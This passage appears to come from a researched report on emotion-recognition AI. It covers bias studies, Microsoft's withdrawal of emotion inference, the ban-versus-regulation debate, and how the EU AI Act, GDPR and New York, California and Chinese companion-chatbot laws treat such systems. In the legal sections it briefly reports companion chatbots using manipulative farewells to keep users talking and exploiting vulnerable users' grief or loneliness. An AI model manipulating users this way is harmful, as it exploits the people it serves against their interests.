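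Fifteen interviews can show what kinds of harm occur but not how often. Nine of the workers were imagining how monitoring would feel, and most of the others, who knew about the monitoring, had public-facing jobs. In *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues analysed written answers from 395 American adults, deliberately oversampling people of colour, people with mental illness and people from gender minorities. About 32% saw no benefit to themselves from emotion AI at work. Others thought it might improve their wellbeing or reduce bias, but also had many worries. The University of Michigan School of Information reports that one participant with several health conditions said knowing about the analysis "would ironically have a negative effect on my mental health".

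### Does the software misread some people more than others?

The best-known evidence of racial bias is Lauren Rhue's 2018 study, *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*. Rhue ran official portraits of 400 professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. The portraits were easy to compare because the players were all men of similar ages, wearing similar clothes and facing the camera. On average, Face++ rated Black players about twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's service rated them about three times as contemptuous.

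Black players might have smiled less, so Rhue compared players with similar smiles. Face++ still rated Black players as angrier. On Microsoft's service, the gap in contempt appeared mainly when expressions were ambiguous and disappeared as smiles widened. Nobody asked the players how they felt, but there is no obvious reason why Black players would be angrier than white players with the same smile. A Black applicant facing such software would have to smile more than a white applicant to get the same score.

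The evidence on autistic people is less direct. In a 2018 meta-analysis, *Facial Expression Production in Autism*, Dominic Trevisan and colleagues found that autistic people make facial expressions less often and for less time than other people, and that observers judge those expressions to be less accurate. They did not find the expressions less intense. The studies they pooled did not test commercial software, but a system trained mostly on other people's faces would probably misread many autistic people, and one that relies on smiles to detect pleasure would miss it in someone who is pleased but doesn't smile. Overall accuracy can hide these errors. If 2% of candidates are autistic, a system could misread every one of them and still be 98% accurate.

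In 2024 Flor Miriam Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that language models tended to attribute anger to men and sadness to women in the same situations. For *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025), Herbert, Sun and colleagues took 1,000 captions describing a person in a scene, swapped the person's gender, and had six models choose from 26 emotions. GPT-4o mini and Mistral each showed a significant difference on one emotion and LLaMA on two, while GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLLaMA showed none.

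The results don't establish the researchers' conclusion that some of these models are biased. Four of the 155 comparisons were significant, but at the usual 5% threshold about eight would look significant by chance even if no model were biased. The results don't show that the models are unbiased either, because the test compared only totals. If changing "he" to "she" turned anger into sadness in 50 captions and did the reverse in 50 others, the totals would stay the same, even though 100 people would have received a different label because of their gender.

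In a second, more informative experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained one copy of Mistral on 200 captions about women and another on 200 about men, then gave both the same 1,000 captions with gender removed. The copy trained on captions about women assigned "suffering" 79 times, compared with 20 for the other copy, and "fear" 23 times, compared with 59. The original photographs may have shown women and men in different situations, which could explain some of the difference. Still, a few hundred examples were enough to change the labels the model assigned to identical descriptions.

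*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compares how language models and people from different cultures express emotion. In an earlier study of 598 people, European Americans expressed emotions that assert the self, such as pride and anger, more strongly than those that connect people, such as friendliness and guilt. Latin Americans did the opposite. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, answered the same questions while playing members of each group. All six reversed the European American pattern, even though their training data contain a great deal of writing by European Americans. The models' answers also varied much less than people's.

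This experiment measured how models express emotion when playing a role, not how well they recognise it. A model with an inaccurate baseline for normal emotion might well misjudge a proud or irritable employee, but that would need a separate test.

None of this shows that the gaps have narrowed. GPT-5 mini did better than GPT-4o mini, but the difference was a single emotion and could easily be due to chance. The newer studies tested gender and culture in text, so they cannot show whether software still reads Black faces as angrier. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's account of the survey on comfort with emotion recognition, people of colour were generally more comfortable with it than white people, except in settings such as job interviews and public spaces. In those settings, a false reading of anger could lose them a job or attract the police.

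### Microsoft's withdrawal

The Microsoft half of Rhue's comparison can no longer be repeated. In June 2022 the company announced that its face service would stop inferring emotions and attributes such as gender and age. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had a year to stop using the feature.

Microsoft's reasons were that experts did not agree on what emotions are, that inferences did not carry over reliably between uses, regions and groups of people, and that the feature raised heightened privacy concerns. The company also warned that customers could misuse it in ways that led to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. Microsoft had once advertised the same emotions as universally communicated by the face.

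Microsoft made an exception for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) used patent records to show that Microsoft is still interested in collecting data on feelings at work, as are other companies including Amazon, Nvidia and Meta, though companies patent many things they never sell.

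### Ban it, or regulate it by purpose?

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, recommended in 2019 that regulators ban emotion recognition in important decisions about people's lives. Article 19, which campaigns for free expression, studied the Chinese market in 2021 and called for a ban on developing, selling and using the technology. EPIC also wants a complete ban. Kate Crawford, who co-founded AI Now, called in *Nature* in 2021 for legal protection from unproven uses in education, health care, employment and criminal justice, which could still allow uses that had been proved to work.

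Others want rules that depend on the purpose. Tampu, in *The phrenological turn*, lists uses that could plausibly help people, such as detecting tired drivers, monitoring pilots' alertness and preventing suicide. As one option, he considers a general ban with exceptions for uses that clearly serve the public, such as health care and research. The European Union has banned emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

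Better accuracy would answer the complaint that the science is weak, but only if researchers can measure it. They can test a drowsiness alarm for drivers by comparing its warnings with what the car does next. But to check whether a system has correctly detected resentment in employees, they have to rely on what the employees tell them, and employees have good reason not to admit resentment.

It could also answer the complaint about unequal errors, but only if the software improved for the groups it now misreads. Better training data might fix the disparity Rhue found. Autistic people are a harder case, because they may not show the expression the software needs.

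The objections about power get stronger as the software improves. Tampu argues that even totally accurate emotion recognition is undesirable if it reduces people's control over their lives, and Corvite and colleagues expect some harms to remain even if accuracy and bias improve. Staff can learn to produce a smile that crude software accepts, but they would have to be happy to pass a perfect system's check. A better system would also have exposed the teacher's dislike of her lesson plans. A federal immigration officer interviewed by Roemmich and colleagues feared that such software would identify officers who disagreed with changes to their work. EPIC warns that employers could use dissatisfaction scores to find and dismiss people who are organising their colleagues.

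Defenders of hiring software can reply that human interviewers also read faces, and that nobody audits their prejudices. Kahn argues similarly that the alternative to such tools is an arbitrary process, not a fair one. This is a good reason to compare the software with human interviewers instead of with a perfect standard. But a prejudiced interviewer affects one employer's candidates, while a fault in a product that 700 employers use can affect the same person in many applications. HireVue's own figures also suggest that employers would lose almost nothing by using the software without facial analysis.

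On driving, EPIC replies that noticing a driver falling asleep doesn't require emotion recognition. Sensors can detect swerving and steering changes, and rules can limit hours at the wheel. This seems right for fatigue, but it doesn't settle whether a system should look for rage. Health care is a harder case. Tampu summarises the argument for a total ban made by Access Now, a digital rights group. The group would refuse even medical exceptions, because inaccurate and biased readings would harm the patients they are meant to help. That argument depends on current accuracy, so a clinical trial could overturn it for a particular use.

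Voluntary use avoids much of the problem when the software reads the feelings of the person who benefits. Seeing AI only partly fits this description, because a blind user chooses to have it describe the faces of people who may not have agreed. It also matters who receives the result. An alarm that wakes a lorry driver protects him, but he has reason to cover the camera if it also reports every yawn to his employer.

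## What does the law allow?

The European Union's AI Act allows an employer to fit a lorry with an alarm that wakes a drowsy driver, but not with a camera that rates the driver's mood. The regulation entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules on emotion recognition depend mainly on what data a system uses, what it infers and where it operates. Data protection law also applies. New York, California and China require companion apps to detect when users are in danger, so some companies must look for the kinds of feelings that other laws discourage them from inferring.

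### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) of the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data obtained by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, lists the face, voice, gait, heartbeat and typing rhythm among its examples.

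The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does, as data that can identify a particular person. Under the GDPR's definition, a shop camera that rated cashiers' moods but couldn't tell them apart might escape the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition. The European Commission uses the broader definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a think tank's analysis, objects that one of the Act's recitals (its explanatory notes) calls for reading the term in light of the GDPR. The Commission's view fits the purpose of the law better, since the cashiers are in the same position whether or not the camera can identify them. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

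The Commission also reads "emotions" broadly, so a vendor can't avoid the rules by calling anger an "attitude". Pain and fatigue don't count, because the Act treats them as physical states. Detecting a smile or a raised voice doesn't count either, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. Coding an action unit differs from naming a feeling in much the same way. In one of the Commission's examples, a broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile. This leaves a loophole, because an employer could make staff act cheerful by counting their smiles and telling them to smile more, without inferring any emotion.

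### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

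The European Commission counts job applicants, volunteers and self-employed people as being in a workplace. Employers may not track the anger of call-centre staff by webcam or voice, or analyse a team's mood in video calls, even to prevent conflict. Schools may not infer pupils' interest or attention. An online exam system may follow a candidate's eyes to catch cheating, but may not check whether the candidate is anxious. The ban covers a language app that reads learners' emotions if a school requires them to use it, but not if they choose it themselves.

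The Commission allows employers to use emotion recognition for personal training, as long as the results don't reach human resources staff or affect the employee's assessment or promotion. Article 5(1)(f) contains no such exception, so a court might be stricter.

The ban is also unclear about intentions. The definition of emotion recognition includes them, but the ban itself mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of software that watches an employee's face in meetings and detects an intention to resign. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority interpret the ban as covering intentions, but a vendor could argue otherwise.

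The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. The European Commission interprets therapeutic use as the use of a certified medical device. In its view, an employer may use emotion recognition to assist an autistic employee, for example, but not to detect burnout or depression, or to monitor stress in general. A hospital that used wristbands to look for burnout among its doctors, as some researchers have tried, would therefore probably break the law if the system inferred emotions.

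Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer may measure a worker's stress if that stress would create a specific danger, such as when the worker operates dangerous machinery, but may not use the results to judge the worker's performance. Prégent's imaginary hospital, which monitors the surgeon Marie, could argue that a distressed surgeon endangers patients. It would also have to show that no less intrusive method would work, such as asking her or having a colleague check on her. That would be difficult because such systems often misread individuals.

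### High-risk status, and its postponement

Outside work and education, the Act generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, test its accuracy, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples, including police body cameras that flag aggressive postures, games that measure players' frustration and cameras that look for aggression in a concert crowd. A watch that monitors its owner's mood is also high-risk, even if nobody else sees the results. The Act separately lists lie detectors and similar tools for police and border authorities as high-risk, so a successor to iBorderCtrl could be legal.

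These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cite late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the necessary authorities. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

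Systems on the market before the new date come under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. A mood-reading product launched in November 2027 might therefore never have to meet them, while an identical product launched a month later would. Companies update software often, so how many older products the rules cover will depend on which updates count as substantial. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

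### Telling people that a system is reading them

Article 50(3) requires organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. The amendment left this duty in place, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* confirm that it has applied since 2 August 2026. For 16 months from that date, a shop that analyses its customers' faces has to put up a notice, but the supplier of the software does not yet have to meet the Act's accuracy requirements.

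People must receive the information by the time of their first exposure, for example through a message before a computer game starts. The duty also covers recordings that an organisation analyses later. But the notice need only reveal that the system is operating, not why, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Reynolds and Picard's ethical contract would have given people more information. The GDPR separately requires organisations to explain the purpose.

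Police do not have to tell people they are using emotion recognition when other law permits them to use it to detect, prevent or investigate crimes, subject to safeguards. Private individuals are also exempt, so someone who wears glasses that read emotions to a friend's dinner party does not have to warn the other guests under the Act. Giving notice does not make an unlawful system lawful, so an employer that tells staff about a banned camera is still breaking the law.

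### Manipulation and vulnerable people

Two other bans matter more for chatbots because they do not depend on biometric data. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting people's vulnerability due to their age, disability or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be an effect of the system without being its aim, so the bans could apply to a chatbot that learns from user feedback to exploit certain people without anyone planning it.

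The requirement of significant harm excludes much of what companion apps do. A farewell message that keeps someone talking for another minute or two is unlikely to meet it. A design that manipulates users into a large financial commitment more clearly does, and BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers* gives it as an example of a banned practice.

Grief and loneliness are not on the list of vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b). If a chatbot used a widow's bereavement to sell her an expensive subscription, the article would protect her only if the chatbot also exploited her age, a disability or her social or economic situation. She might still have a case under the broader ban on manipulation. The European Commission says that companies may use emotion recognition to choose adverts for customers, but that this can still break the bans on manipulation and exploitation.

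### The gap over written text

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the workplace ban does not cover inferring emotions from the content of written text, because the words are not biometric data, but it does cover inferring them from how someone types. An employer may therefore search staff emails for signs of resentment without breaking Article 5(1)(f), but may not analyse their faces for the same purpose.

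A ban on inferring emotions from text could catch ordinary assistants and translation tools, which is a practical reason to leave text out. But the Commission justifies the workplace ban partly by the imbalance of power between employers and staff, which is the same whichever kind of data the employer uses. A manager may also learn far more from an email about a planned strike than from a scowl.

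Under a separate heading, the Act classes systems that screen job applicants or monitor workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk, whatever data they use. An employer could still analyse staff emails for resentment after December 2027, but the software would probably have to meet the high-risk requirements.

Speech is harder to classify, because a recording contains both words and tone. A vendor could transcribe calls, delete the audio and analyse only the words, which would probably put its product outside the ban. The ban would apply if the product also used employees' tone of voice to infer their feelings. Many current speech models process words and tone together, so a vendor that used one would find it hard to prove that tone did not affect the results.

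### Chatbots and voice assistants

In its 2026 draft, the European Commission does not treat text-based companions as high-risk in themselves, but they may become high-risk if they are intended to infer emotions from voice or video calls. Google's Affective Dialog setting, which interprets a user's tone of voice, seems to fit that description.

The word "intended" makes other voice assistants harder to classify. Suppose a general voice model becomes gentler when a user sounds tearful, although its developer never designed or advertised that ability. It is intended for conversation, but it still responds to emotion in the user's voice. The Future of Privacy Forum raises a similar doubt about meeting software that transcribes speech but can also infer emotions. The Commission plans to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality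 Unlocked*.

### Four systems classified

The table applies the Act's rules on emotion recognition to four products.

| System | Biometric data? | Emotion? | Aimed at staff or students? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera rating employees' moods | Yes, faces | Yes | Yes | Banned |
| Call centre analysing customers' voices | Yes, voices | Yes | No | Allowed with notice; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
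| Driver-fatigue alarm | Yes, faces and eyes | No, fatigue is a physical state | Sometimes | Outside these rules |
| Chatbot inferring sadness from typed words | No | Yes | Usually not | Outside these rules |

Small changes to a product can change how the law treats it. If the call centre's software also scores the emotions of the agent on the line, that part is banned. If the fatigue alarm is changed to detect rage as well, it infers an emotion. A haulage company would then have to rely on the safety exception to use it, and in a private car the system would be high-risk.

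A chatbot that measures typing rhythm to infer sadness uses biometric data. It would be high-risk in a consumer app and banned in a school that required pupils to use it, unless a medical or safety exception applied. An ordinary chatbot, which infers sadness only from the user's words, is still subject to the bans on manipulation and must make clear that it is an AI unless that is obvious.

### Data protection and the Budapest Bank case

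In 2022, before the AI Act, Hungary's data protection authority used the GDPR to fine Budapest Bank 250 million forints (well over half a million euros) over its use of emotion recognition. The bank's software analysed recorded customer-service calls for keywords and signs of emotion, and helped staff decide which dissatisfied customers to call back. The bank had not properly told callers about this analysis.

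According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority found that the bank had broken several of the GDPR's main principles and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. The GDPR lets a company process ordinary personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that people's interests and rights do not outweigh. The authority held that the bank had to weigh its employees' interests separately from its customers', because employees are in a subordinate position. The AI Act later banned this kind of emotion analysis on employees for much the same reason, but permits it on customers if companies meet its conditions.

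The authority did not classify the emotional data as biometric data under the GDPR, a classification that would have brought stricter rules. The same voice recording can therefore count as biometric data under one European law but only as ordinary personal data under the GDPR.

The GDPR also covers text, so it partly fills the gap in the AI Act. If a chatbot company stores a note that a user is lonely, the note is personal data even if it is wrong, and the user can ask to see it and have it corrected. A note that someone is depressed probably counts as health data because it resembles a diagnosis, while a note that someone is sad or recently bereaved probably does not. Companies may use health data only on narrower grounds, such as explicit consent.

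### Laws that require companies to notice distress

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must refer those users to crisis services. During long sessions, they must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Unlike the EU's definition of emotion recognition, New York's includes text analysis.

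California's SB 243 followed, taking effect on 1 January 2026. It bars operators from running a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm to crisis services. Operators must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made, without including personal information. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

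China went further with its measures on human-like interaction services, which five government bodies jointly issued on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures cover services that simulate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and teaching tools that do not provide such interaction. Providers may not encourage emotional dependence by catering to users excessively, or emotionally manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. They also may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors.

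Some of these rules cover practices that the EU's ban would probably miss. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not hold the user back by continuing the conversation. Most of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found would break this rule, and no one would have to prove significant harm. The service must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use.

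Article 13 requires providers to detect distress. They must promptly identify risks to users' safety while protecting their privacy, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the final text by the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所. If providers discover extreme emotional swings, the service must produce calming messages and encourage the user to seek help. If a user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers must collect these contact details when people register, whereas OpenAI's trusted contact is optional.

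An earlier draft explicitly required providers to be able to identify the user's state, according to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*. The final text refers to safety risks instead and adds the condition about privacy, but a provider can hardly spot extreme emotional swings without some monitoring of users' emotions.

辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the Chinese draft with the two American laws and argues that the American ones leave the relationship to the user and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. This is broadly right about adults, though it plays down the reminders. Companies have to infer more under China's rules, because the New York and California laws cover what users express, while China's also cover emotional swings and dependence that users may never mention.

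### Detecting distress while limiting inference

These duties conflict with limits on inference most clearly when users speak. The EU's definition of an emotion recognition system includes inferring intentions, so it would cover a companion that inferred suicidal intention from a trembling voice, but not one that found it in a transcript. A company could therefore meet New York's duty and avoid the EU's high-risk rules by checking only users' words, but it might miss someone whose voice was the only sign. A school would need the medical or safety exception to detect suicidal intentions from pupils' voices.

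Penalties can also make companies too quick to raise an alarm. If a new law raises the cost to a company of missing a crisis from three times that of a false alarm to nine times, raising an alarm becomes worthwhile at a 10% chance of a crisis instead of 25%. The company then contacts more people's relatives on weaker evidence. Privacy law can partly offset this, but only if regulators also penalise unnecessary alarms.

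董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Chinese measures for relying on a single criterion to identify vulnerable users, and propose taking mental state into account. The proposal addresses a weakness that the EU's list shares, since that list leaves out loneliness and grief. But a company can check a user's age once, whereas it would have to keep assessing users' mental states to know whom to protect, which would create the kind of record that a manipulative company would want.

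The conflict is easier to manage if the law restricts how data can be used after detection. The Commission does not allow employers relying on the AI Act's safety exception to use the data for any other purpose. China requires providers to have consent or a legal basis before they share users' conversations with third parties, and separate consent before they train models on sensitive parts of those conversations. California's SB 243 keeps personal information out of the annual reports. It does not itself stop operators from using the results of their checks for other purposes, but the state's general privacy law still applies.

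### Enforcement so far

Privacy authorities have brought the clearest European cases. Besides the Hungarian fine, Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion app Replika in February 2023, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined the app's developer, Luka, €5 million, partly for using people's data without a proper legal basis and for having no effective age checks. The case did not address whether the app inferred emotions or how accurately it did so.

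No fine for emotion recognition under the AI Act appears to be public yet. Authorities have been able to impose fines for banned practices since August 2025, but the delays in setting up national authorities also affected enforcement. According to Orrick, the 2026 amendment gave the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company develops both the system and the model. That would include assistants such as ChatGPT, so one office would supervise many of the products people confide in.

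In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to provide information about their companion chatbots for a study, without accusing them of wrongdoing. China's fines range from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000), which is trivial for a large company, but the authorities can also order a service to shut down.

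The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published a voluntary standard, IEEE 7014, in 2024 to guide the ethical design and use of systems with "emulated empathy". It covers systems that identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotional states, whether or not they use biometric data. It therefore includes text chatbots, which largely fall outside the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition. Following the standard does not prove compliance with the AI Act, because only standards that the EU has formally recognised can serve that purpose. Ignoring it carries no penalty unless, for example, a customer's contract requires it.
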